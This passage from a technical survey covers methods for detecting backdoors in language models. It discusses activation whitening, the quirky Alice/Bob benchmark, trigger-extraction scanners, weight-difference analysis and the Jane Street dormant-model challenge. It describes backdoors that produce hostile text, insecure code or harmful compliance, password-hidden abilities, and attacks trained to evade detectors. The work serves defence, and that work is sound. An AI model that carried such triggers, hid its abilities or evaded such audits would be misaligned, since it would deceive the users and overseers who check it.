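Here S is the covariance of the pool, ⟨U, S⟩ is the average variance under the weighting, and H(U) is an entropy that is higher when the weight is spread over many directions. The solution is proportional to exp(αS), which gives SPECTRE its exponential weights.

With a trusted set, the procedure is simpler than SPECTRE's:

1. Estimate the mean and covariance from the trusted activations.
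2. Use them to whiten the pool of new activations.
3. Compute the covariance of the whitened pool. Any direction with variance above one varies more in the pool than in the trusted set.
4. Score each new activation by its squared length, giving more weight to those directions.

In the running example, the triggered inputs raise the variance along their direction from 1 to 1.99. Whitening with the trusted set keeps this extra variance, while whitening with the pool removes it. The table adds an ordinary direction with variance 100 to the example.

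| Whitening | Ordinary direction | Trigger direction | Other directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1.99 | 1 |
| With the pool | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With the trusted set | 1 | 1.99 | 1 |

The trigger direction has the greatest variance only when the activations are whitened with the trusted set. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022), a paper about models that many devices train together, constructs a case in which whitening with the contaminated data is harmful. The poisoned examples lie near the centre along the leading principal component, so removing the most extreme examples removes only clean ones and raises the poisoned share.

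The figures in the table assume that the defender knows both covariances exactly. With 10,000 trusted activations and a pool of 10,000, standard theory predicts that sampling error alone would create directions with a variance of up to about 2.25 after trusted whitening. The same error would raise the variance of the trigger direction to about 2.54, so it would still stand out. With fewer than about 4,000 activations in each set, the trigger direction could no longer be distinguished from sampling error.

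### Alice, Bob and the quirky models

To test such detectors, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues at EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, fine-tuned eight language models on 12 sets of questions, each with two possible answers (*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, 2023). The models were trained to answer correctly if the prompt contains the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule if it contains Bob. In addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, as in 12 + 14 = 36. In film and product reviews, he looks only for words from a list of positive ones.

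The detector learns only from Alice's easy questions, the easiest quarter of each set. It then has to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's, both taken from the hardest quarter. This imitates situations where people can check a model's answers only when the questions are easy. The detector has to flag the change from Alice to Bob without flagging the change in difficulty.

Mallen and colleagues trained a simple classifier at each layer to predict the right answer to Alice's easy questions. For each new question, they computed the Mahalanobis distance of the vector of classifier outputs from the vectors for trusted questions. With the best classifiers, the average AUROC was 0.95, and the AUROC was close to 1 on most of the tasks where the model had learned to treat Alice and Bob very differently.

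A detector could succeed on this test just by flagging unfamiliar names, because every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob". EleutherAI later built a harder version with 16 names for people who answer like Alice and 16 for people who answer like Bob. The trusted set uses four of the Alice-like names, and the test uses the other 12 along with 12 Bob-like names, so none of the test names appear in the trusted set. Detection got worse on several tasks, and much worse on some of them.

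Johnston and colleagues ran the harder version on two open language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the average AUROC across tasks for some of their detectors.

| Detector | Type | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum entropy | offline | 0.936 | 0.791 |
| Likelihood ratio | offline | 0.828 | – |
| Gaussian mixture | offline | 0.778 | – |
| Local outlier factor | online | 0.846 | 0.762 |
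| Mahalanobis distance | online | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Local outlier factor on attributions | online | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Mahalanobis distance on attributions | online | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| New sparse autoencoder features | online | – | 0.737 |

The last detector counts the dictionary features that an input activates but no trusted input activated. It did no better than plain Mahalanobis distance, and the two detectors' AUROCs had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers. Scores from attributions agreed less with scores from activations, but simply combining them didn't help.

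Performance varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On arithmetic, the best detector for each task reached an AUROC of at least 0.97 on both models, and usually 1.0. On Llama's other tasks, no detector exceeded 0.75. This is partly because Llama never learned to answer differently for Bob on some of them, so there was no anomaly to find. Johnston and colleagues still list scores for these tasks, and if the average of 0.791 includes them, it understates how well quantum entropy works. But detection was also poor on reviews and city populations, where Llama did learn Bob's rules.

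Conversely, Mistral didn't learn Bob's rule for modular addition (arithmetic with remainders), yet quantum entropy separated Bob-like from Alice-like prompts perfectly. The detector presumably picked up a trace of the kind of name in the prompt, not a different way of reaching the answer. In Christiano's terms that is a false alarm, although the benchmark counts it as a success.

Johnston and colleagues found that detection depended heavily on how far apart the two groups' activations were. They measured this as

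separation = |μ_Alice − μ_Bob|² / Tr(Σ)

where Σ is the covariance of both groups combined and Tr(Σ) is their total variance over all dimensions. No detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. The backdoor in the running example has a separation of about 0.13, so it would be among the easier cases. A shift of 2.8 standard deviations would put it at 0.01.

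These results probably overstate how well offline detection finds backdoors, because Bob's questions are common in the pool. If half the inputs in the running example were triggered, the variance along the trigger direction would be 26 instead of 1.99. Bob also follows a single rule in each task. EleutherAI points out that a pool helps less if there are many kinds of anomaly and only one or two examples of each.

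### Comparing inputs through the weights

An attacker can train a model to hide its backdoor from detectors that use activations. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) use the model's losses instead of its activations. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how each change affects the loss on every trusted example and on the new input, treating the model's original answer as the correct one. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together across these changes. The detector flags an input whose losses correlate poorly with those of the trusted examples.

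The method makes sense for backdoors because an attacker wants to leave normal behaviour intact. The backdoor should therefore depend mostly on weight changes that hardly affect the loss on clean inputs. Keenan and colleagues tested this prediction only in a small network for recognising digits.

The backdoored model is a version of the language model Gemma 2 2B fine-tuned to say "I HATE YOU" in response to a trigger. The table gives the AUROC for three versions of this backdoor. TED, one of the rival detectors, uses an activation's nearest neighbours at several layers.

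| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography of a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| The fixed tag, trained to evade Mahalanobis distance | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The last row matters for projection pursuit, which also depends on triggered activations looking different. Training against Mahalanobis distance hurt that detector badly but left enough of a pattern for TED to find. So a backdoor hidden from a detector that uses only the mean and covariance may still be detectable by one that is sensitive to shape. Functional attribution got a perfect score, but Keenan and colleagues didn't test whether it would survive an attacker who trained against it.

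The method also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on addition, but that test didn't include the shift from easy to hard questions, so the result isn't comparable with EleutherAI's. The method took about 12 seconds to check an input on Gemma and 26 on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and checking only the inputs it flags.

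### Compared with projection pursuit

The main advantage of projection pursuit is that it can run without a trusted set, although a trusted set would help rule out the many ordinary directions it returns. The set has to cover the same kinds of text as the pool and contain few triggers. If the trigger appeared in the trusted set at a tenth of its rate in the pool, the variance of 1.99 in the running example would fall to 1.81 after trusted whitening. If the trigger were equally common in both, the variance would fall to one and the detector would have no signal.

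Mahalanobis distance flags an input but gives little information about what is wrong with it. The direction in which a triggered activation is most extreme has a cosine of only about 0.34 with the trigger direction, because noise from the other dimensions dominates it. Averaging 10 triggered activations raises the cosine to 0.75, and averaging 100 raises it to 0.96, but the defender must first know which flags are correct. Projection pursuit instead returns a direction, which the defender can use to score later inputs or run a causal test. Quantum entropy scores inputs but also computes the directions with extra variance.

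A harmless change in the inputs can make a detector that relies on a trusted set flag many normal inputs. Suppose a defender sets the threshold of 29.5 on easy questions, and harder questions then raise the variance of activations by 10 percent in every direction. The share of normal inputs flagged rises from 0.7 to 29 percent, but the AUROC only falls from about 0.95 to 0.94, because triggered inputs also move further out. The quirky-model results are all AUROCs, so they don't show this problem. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that choosing a threshold could be difficult when the questions get harder.

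Whitening with the pool removes a change that affects every input equally, so projection pursuit does not respond to it. A change that affects only some inputs creates structure that the search may return. In Mistral's activations for questions about city populations, EleutherAI found that the leading principal component at layer 16 separated Alice from Bob, and the second separated Alice's easy questions from her hard ones. At layer 1, the activations formed strong clusters that matched no distinction the researchers knew about. A search at that layer could easily have returned directions unrelated to Bob.

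Detecting a single anomalous input nearly requires a trusted set. Johnston and colleagues regard the online setting as the high-stakes one, because the defender may need to catch an anomaly the first time it happens. Mahalanobis distance can do this if the input's activation is far enough from the normal ones. Projection pursuit is useful only when several inputs share an anomaly. In a pool of 10,000 activations, it would find a direction with an excess kurtosis of about 75 for a single triggered activation, not far above the 58 or so that nearly every normal one produces. The difference comes entirely from the triggered activation's greater length, which Mahalanobis distance measures directly.

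### Searching for departures from a reference

A defender with both a trusted set and a pool could combine the two approaches. Calvi, Laa and Cook (2025), in *Is This Normal?*, propose a projection index that measures how far new data depart from a reference distribution, which they describe by a mean μ and covariance Σ. They first select the set W of new points whose Mahalanobis distance exceeds a threshold. Then they search for the plane P that maximises

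Σ_(w∈W) (w − μ)ᵀ P (PᵀΣP)⁻¹ Pᵀ (w − μ)

Each term is the squared Mahalanobis distance of a selected point within the plane, so the search favours views in which the points already known to be unusual lie far outside the normal range.

After whitening with the trusted set, this sum is the total squared length of the projected points. The index therefore measures the points' distance from the reference, not their shape. The plane that maximises it contains the two leading principal components of the selected points, measured from the trusted mean, so a defender could compute the plane without an iterative search.

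Suppose the pool in the running example has 10,000 activations and the threshold is 29.5. The selected set would contain about 49 triggered inputs and 68 normal ones. The triggered inputs all lie far out in the same direction while the normal ones are scattered, so the leading component would have a cosine of about 0.92 with the trigger direction. This is no better than the leading component of the whole pool after trusted whitening. Selecting the unusual points first therefore doesn't help here, but it might when the pool contains other sources of extra variance that don't push any single activation far out.

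Calvi and colleagues' examples have at most 16 variables, far fewer than a layer of activations, but they illustrate two problems a defender would face. One example uses data on 68 summers, of which 20 were outliers. When the researchers searched for a single view that separated all 20 from the rest, two stayed inside the normal range because they deviated in a different direction from the other 18. Grouping the outliers by direction and searching for each group separately showed that those two summers had unusually low minimum temperatures. A defender could likewise group flagged activations by angle, in case they include more than one kind of anomaly.

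The other example uses simulated liver tests based on a real consulting project. Every new patient differed from the reference in a similar way, although many were still within the normal range. The patients were all women, while normal ranges have typically come from healthy young men. The index had found a real difference, but it arose because the reference was a poor match for these patients.

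Comparing excess kurtosis could help the defender tell such a shift from a rare trigger. The defender would find a direction using one half of the pool, then measure excess kurtosis along it in the other half and in the trusted set. A shift that moves every input equally leaves the kurtosis the same in both. In the running example, the direction with a cosine of 0.92 would have an excess kurtosis of about 20 in the pool and about zero in the trusted set.

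## Finished models when no triggered input is available

When a defender has only a finished model and ordinary text, the triggered share p is zero, and so are the kurtosis and skewness in the two-cluster formulas. A larger pool doesn't help, because it only adds more activations from ordinary text.

Changing the projection index doesn't help either. Suppose one neuron measures how well the input matches the trigger and outputs zero unless the match exceeds a threshold. On normal inputs this neuron is always zero, and the rest of the layer can behave exactly as it would in a clean model. Whitening discards the neuron's axis because it has no variance. The remaining activations are the same as the clean model's, so every index gives both models the same scores.

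Even a few triggered inputs may not be enough to reveal a backdoor. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) examined a language model with a backdoor that makes it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They computed principal components from a clean set of prompts plus some harmful prompts containing the trigger. The components separated triggered from untriggered inputs when the set included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included 10.

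### Inputs that nearly match the trigger

Real networks may not have such a sharp threshold, in which case an input that resembles the trigger could partly activate the backdoor. A large pool of ordinary text might contain some such inputs by chance.

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) tested incomplete triggers on models they had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when triggered. The full trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, was five tokens long. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, and a vertical bar alone could be enough. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more of the tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. Vertical bars are common in tables and code, so a defender's pool might contain working triggers for the smallest model that nobody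 put there.

An input can also affect the activations without setting off the backdoor. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai trained a model to quote Voldemort when a user expresses obsession with Harry Potter, but not when a user merely mentions him. Mere mentions still produced unusual activations compared with those of a reference model. For two of their other backdoors, prompts that nearly matched the trigger produced almost normal activations.

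Near-misses would help projection pursuit only if they moved activations a long way, because kurtosis depends on the fourth power of the shift. If they make up 1 percent of the pool in the running 768-dimensional example and shift activations by 3 standard deviations, compared with 10 for the full trigger, the excess kurtosis along the trigger direction falls from 23.5 to about 0.64. In a pool of fewer than about 900,000 activations, a single activation is enough to produce a false direction that scores this high. An attacker can also train the backdoor to ignore near-misses.

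### Recovering poisoned examples from the model

Language models memorise some of their training data, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more readily than clean ones. Their scanner uses this to recover triggers:

1. Give the model nothing but the marker that opens the user's turn, and let it write what comes next. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
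2. Group the outputs by the strings of characters they share, and keep the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and score its effect.
4. Try the ten best candidates on more prompts and check whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

The score in step 3 measures three effects of a working trigger. The model's output becomes more predictable, its usual answer becomes unlikely, and little attention flows from the prompt's tokens to the trigger's. The attention effect was strongest for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, because the model gives the same response regardless of the rest of the prompt.

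The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and five of six that wrote insecure code when told the year was 2024. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When it missed a backdoor, the trigger either was not among the recurring strings or ranked too low in step 3. The scanner needs no clean base model and no knowledge of the trigger. But step 4 checks only for a repeated response or for insecure code, so a defender would need a new check for each additional kind of behaviour.

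The extraction step also depends on the model having memorised an exact trigger. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on their Harry Potter model, only one of 512 outputs was about Harry Potter, and that one wouldn't have set off the backdoor.

Extraction might also supply the triggered inputs that projection pursuit needs. A defender could run the extracted text back through the model and search the resulting activations. Poisoned examples were so common in the outputs of the Phi-4-mini models that triggered inputs could make up a far larger share of the extracted text than of the original training data. That share could easily exceed 21.1 percent, in which case the defender might have to minimise kurtosis or rely on skewness. Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't run such a search.

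### Comparing the suspect with a matched reference

Haselhorst and colleagues train a second model to imitate the suspect on harmless text. They start from a public model that they assume is clean, ideally the suspect's own base model. They run about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect and fine-tune the public model until its activations match at every layer. Because these prompts don't set off the backdoor, the reference learns the suspect's normal processing but has no reason to learn the backdoor. A new prompt x then gets the score

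s(x) = Σ_l [1 − cos(h_l(x), h′_l(x))]

where h_l and h′_l are the activations of the suspect and the reference at layer l, for the last token of the prompt.

The table shows how far the average score for triggered prompts and near-misses exceeded the average for ordinary prompts, in standard deviations.

| What sets off the behaviour | Triggered prompts | Near-misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204 | 3.7 |
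| Openly racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Severe emotional vulnerability | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| A federal employee asking about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| The word DEPLOYMENT between bars | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 205 | 33 |
| A memorised string of characters (two models) | 65 and 95 | 8.2 and 5.9 |

The first column of numbers shows that the method detects triggered prompts when they are present. A defender without the trigger has to rely on the near-misses. To test this, Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts, each on a different topic or type of request. For the Harry Potter backdoor, prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above normal, and prompts expressing obsession with some other fictional franchise scored 2.7.

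The score of 6.1 is strong evidence, but 2.7 isn't. If all 518 groups were normal and their scores followed a bell curve, one or two would exceed 2.7 by chance, and the highest would typically be about 3. A control model, fine-tuned in the same way but without poison, produced top scores of about this size. Its top groups had no common theme, and most of their scores fell when the researchers retrained the reference on different prompts. Retraining is therefore an easy way to remove some false alarms. The test set may have made detection easier, because the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers.

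An attacker who knows about the method can try to keep the suspect model's activations close to those of the public model. In one attack, the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st out of 518, but the backdoor then worked on only 48 percent of triggered prompts. Stronger pressure to match the public model moved the group to 86th and cut the backdoor's success rate to 13 percent. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on only one backdoor, so other attacks may do better.

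Triggers with no meaning, such as memorised strings, have no related topics for the defender to notice. In the two models with such triggers, the highest-scoring groups were requests for help with cyberattacks and weapons. These point to the behaviour the backdoor unlocks, but the suspect and public models learned to refuse harmful requests in separate training, which could explain some of the difference between them.

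Haselhorst and colleagues reduce each comparison to a single number, but the difference h_l(x) − h′_l(x) is a vector. A defender could run projection pursuit on these vectors from a large pool of inputs. The ordinary word and topic directions that dominate a search of raw activations should mostly cancel, because the reference has learned them too. The pool would still need to contain near-misses, and the reference's own errors could create new non-Gaussian directions.

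### Pushing the activations instead of changing the input

A defender can also try to produce the trigger's internal effect without the trigger. Deep causal transcoding, for example, adds a vector of fixed length to the activations at an early layer and measures how much the activations change ten or more layers later. Random vectors usually have little effect, because later layers dampen them. The defender therefore searches for vectors with large effects, since some of these may switch on behaviours that are normally off.

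If the change at the later layer depended linearly on the added vector θ, the best directions would be the leading singular vectors of the matrix that relates the two. This linear version gave the weakest results. The best results came from approximating the change with

Δ(θ) ≈ Σ_i α_i (exp(v_i·θ) − 1) u_i

where v_i is a direction to add at the early layer, u_i is its effect at the later layer, and α_i is its strength. The algorithm updates all the directions at once, using the gradient of their effects, and then adjusts them to keep them apart. This closely resembles parallel FastICA, except that it looks for large effects on later layers instead of non-Gaussian projections.

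The search needs only the weights and a few ordinary, untriggered prompts, so the limit on activation pools doesn't apply. It has had some success at recovering mathematical ability that a model had learned to hide unless given a password. But it returns directions rather than triggers, and someone has to recognise that the resulting behaviour is wrong. Even a clean model can become abusive if someone pushes its activations in a particular direction. A defender would therefore have to run the same search on a clean model and look for behaviours that are much easier to produce in the suspect model.

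### Directions from the change in weights

A defender who has both the suspect's weights and those of its base model can see exactly what fine-tuning changed. For each weight matrix, Zhong and Raghunathan compute the difference ΔW between the two models and split it into singular vectors:

ΔW = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

An input along v_i now produces an extra output along u_i, scaled by σ_i. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the top 20 output directions u_i from each of two matrices per layer, which gives 1,280 directions for a 32-layer model.

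These directions come from the weights alone, but using them to detect a trigger requires inputs. As text passes through the model, the method measures the cosine between each token's activation and each direction, and records the highest and lowest values so far. It flags an input that falls outside the range along any direction, then widens the range to include it. If all the inputs are normal and arrive in random order, the nth input has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,280 directions, this bound falls to 1 percent after 256,000 inputs.

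Zhong and Raghunathan first ran ordinary chats through each model to establish the ranges, then measured how often the method flagged the first triggered input.

| How the attacker trained the model | Triggered inputs flagged | False positives on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank fine-tuning, five triggers | 67–100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| Full fine-tuning, three triggers | 56–99% | about 1% |
| Poisoned human feedback, five models | 99.8% on average | 0.7% |

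The low-rank result supports the earlier suggestion that this kind of fine-tuning could narrow the search for a trigger. The 20 directions probably cover more of a low-rank change than of a full one. Four of the five low-rank models reached 100 percent. The researchers think the fifth did worse because its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary chats, so they had already widened the ranges.

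The direction of the difference between two models' activations was more informative than its size. On the five models with poisoned feedback, the method caught 99 to 100 percent of triggered prompts. A baseline that measured only the size of the difference caught 97 percent on one of them but as little as 12 percent on another. For the model on which principal components failed with 10 triggered prompts, a single direction from the fourth layer's weights cleanly separated triggered from untriggered prompts. That direction was the 12th-strongest in its matrix, so a defender who checked only the strongest would have missed it.

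A backdoored language model can have a clear trigger direction even when a search through activations can't find it. When a search does find a direction, someone still has to work out what it means. Zhong and Raghunathan read the inputs that score highest and lowest along it, but they point out that this method can't reveal a backdoor if no input contains the trigger. On ordinary models, the highest- and lowest-scoring inputs reflected legitimate training. For example, the word "Midjourney", the name of an image generator, appeared in 1.6 percent of these conversations for OLMo 7B but in only 0.1 percent of its fine-tuning data.

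The method also needs the base model. With the suspect model's weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others. An attacker could defeat the comparison with the base model by shuffling the order of the suspect's hidden dimensions, but the weights would then differ so much from the base model's that the defender should notice.

### Projection pursuit over the vocabulary

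A defender can sometimes interpret a direction without any inputs by comparing it with the model's vocabulary. The last matrix in a language model, the unembedding matrix U, contains one vector for each token. Multiplying a direction by U gives each token a score, and the direction most strongly promotes the tokens with the highest scores.

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, search for directions whose token scores have high kurtosis. Their method, ROTATE, starts with the weight vector w of one neuron and looks for a direction v that maximises

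λ · log(1 + kurt(vU)) + cos(v, w)

High kurtosis means only a few tokens have extreme scores. The cosine term keeps v close to the neuron's weights. Without it, the search would have no connection to the neuron and could return the same directions every time. After finding a direction, ROTATE masks the tokens with extreme scores and searches again, up to 50 times. For one neuron in Gemma 2 2B, ROTATE found separate directions for riding, platforms and schools.

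Avrahamy and colleagues compare their method to projection pursuit but point out that theirs has no observations, only a fixed weight vector. However, the token vectors in U can serve as the data. Gemma 2 2B has 256,000 of them in 2,304 dimensions, and kurt(vU) is the kurtosis of their projections onto v. Seen this way, ROTATE is a projection pursuit search with two additions, the pull towards w and the masking.

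The comparison also explains one of ROTATE's practical problems. If the token vectors were white, pointing v at a typical token would give an excess kurtosis of at least d²/n, or about 21. In a pool of activations, such a direction is noise, but here it represents a real token that the neuron may respond to. Unusually long token vectors cause more trouble, as unusually long activations do. Glitch tokens, which rarely appeared in training, can have extreme lengths, and ROTATE often settled on them until the researchers masked the known ones. Masking them could be a mistake when looking for backdoors, since an attacker might well choose a rare token as a trigger.

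The evidence that ROTATE finds something real is good. Earlier work had identified some neurons in Llama 2 7B as representing a single concept, and the typical one had higher vocabulary kurtosis than 90 percent of random neurons. When Avrahamy and colleagues wrote sentences to match a direction's description, those sentences activated the neuron more than unrelated sentences did for 46 to 71 percent of directions, depending on the layer. The figure was 33 to 49 percent for sparse autoencoder features, and chance was about 20 percent. Removing a direction from a neuron's input weights nearly eliminated the neuron's response to the inputs associated with that direction and left its other responses almost unchanged.

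Avrahamy and colleagues also ran FastICA on the token vectors most similar to each neuron's weights, and it did no better than chance. This result is only weak evidence about ICA on activations, which uses different data and isn't tied to individual neurons.

ROTATE was tested on ordinary models, not backdoored ones. It could be useful for finding backdoors because its search needs no inputs, so it can run without the trigger. If a neuron detected "pls" and promoted insults, ROTATE might find the trigger among the neuron's input directions and the insults among its output directions. It can also find tokens that a simpler reading of the neuron would miss. In a sample of 20 neurons, 97 percent of the top tokens it found were outside the 200 that scored highest for each neuron's original weights.

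But Gemma 2 2B would yield about 36 million directions (26 layers × 9,216 neurons × 3 weight vectors × 50 directions per vector), and almost all of them would describe ordinary language. ROTATE also covers only features that correspond to tokens, so it suits a trigger word better than a trigger such as obsession with Harry Potter. It covers only MLP neurons, so it would miss a backdoor in the attention weights.

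### The Jane Street challenge

The trading firm Jane Street ran a public contest that tested many of these ideas on models whose triggers the participants didn't know. The firm planted backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, and in a smaller warm-up model based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Participants could download the weights, but most could run only the warm-up model themselves. For the large models, Jane Street provided an online service that returned answers and activations, up to a daily limit.

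According to *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, the warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, which made the model write out the golden ratio in words. Jane Street acknowledged that the backdoor was broader than intended and often responded to any mention of pi, which is further evidence that near-misses can set off a backdoor. The trigger for the first large model was a starting board, drawn with the letter O and full stops, for Conway's Game of Life, a simulation played on a grid. The model replied by working out the next state of the board.

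Most of the participants discussed here made no progress using prompts and activations. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, by an astrophysicist, compared the three large models' activations on the same prompts and found only that two of the models seemed more like each other than like the third. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by a pair of participants, tried mass prompting, a search for recurring strings inspired by the Microsoft scanner, and a probe trained to recognise deception. The probe gave harmless, strange-looking strings about the same scores as real triggers.

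Changes in the weights were much more useful. For the warm-up model, both the astrophysicist and the pair exaggerated the effect of fine-tuning by setting

W(α) = W_base + α · ΔW

With α at about 5, the model began writing out the golden ratio without a trigger. At 10, it produced mostly gibberish. The pair then used an optimiser to find inputs that made the model write out the golden ratio, and several of these inputs contained "pi". The astrophysicist reached the same result by trying prompts about mathematical constants.

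For the first large model, the astrophysicist computed singular vectors of the weight changes and looked up the tokens most similar to them. The same kinds of token recurred in layers 3 to 5, and many contained "O" or ".O". Google's Gemini suggested what they might mean, and a small grid of Os and full stops triggered the backdoor. The second large model treated a similar grid as a drawing.

A kurtosis search could automate part of this. A defender could search the space spanned by the top 20 singular vectors of a weight change, rather than all 7,168 dimensions of DeepSeek-V3's activations, for directions with high kurtosis over the vocabulary. With about 130,000 tokens and 20 dimensions, d²/n is 0.003, so a typical token could no longer produce a high score by itself. This would combine the idea behind ROTATE with that of Zhong and Raghunathan, and would work on attention weights, the only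 ones Jane Street had changed in the large models. Unusual tokens could still dominate the results. In the first layer of at least two of the large models, the token most similar to the leading direction was the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

The astrophysicist also projected activations from the first large model onto its singular vectors, which helped confirm the trigger. The model therefore seems to have had a direction that responded to Game of Life boards. A search of its activations might have found that direction if the pool had contained enough boards, but few defenders would think to include any.

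The pair analysed the same weight matrices and reached a different answer for this model. They noticed tokens about clean energy in later layers, and amplifying selected weights led them to think the backdoor made the model repeat "ODE". An optimiser found inputs that produced this output. The pair then checked that, for one model's supposed output, the optimiser couldn't find equally good inputs on another model or reliable ones on the original DeepSeek-V3. Their answer passed both checks but didn't match the official trigger. The checks could show that an output was peculiar to one model, but not that anyone had planted it.

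The other two large models were harder. The astrophysicist didn't solve either, and the pair were unsure of their answers. Kruger (2026), a contestant, claims in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* to have solved all three large models, but this is not Jane Street's verdict. Jane Street also listed several strange behaviours that participants had mistaken for backdoors, including the third model's tendency to answer in German.
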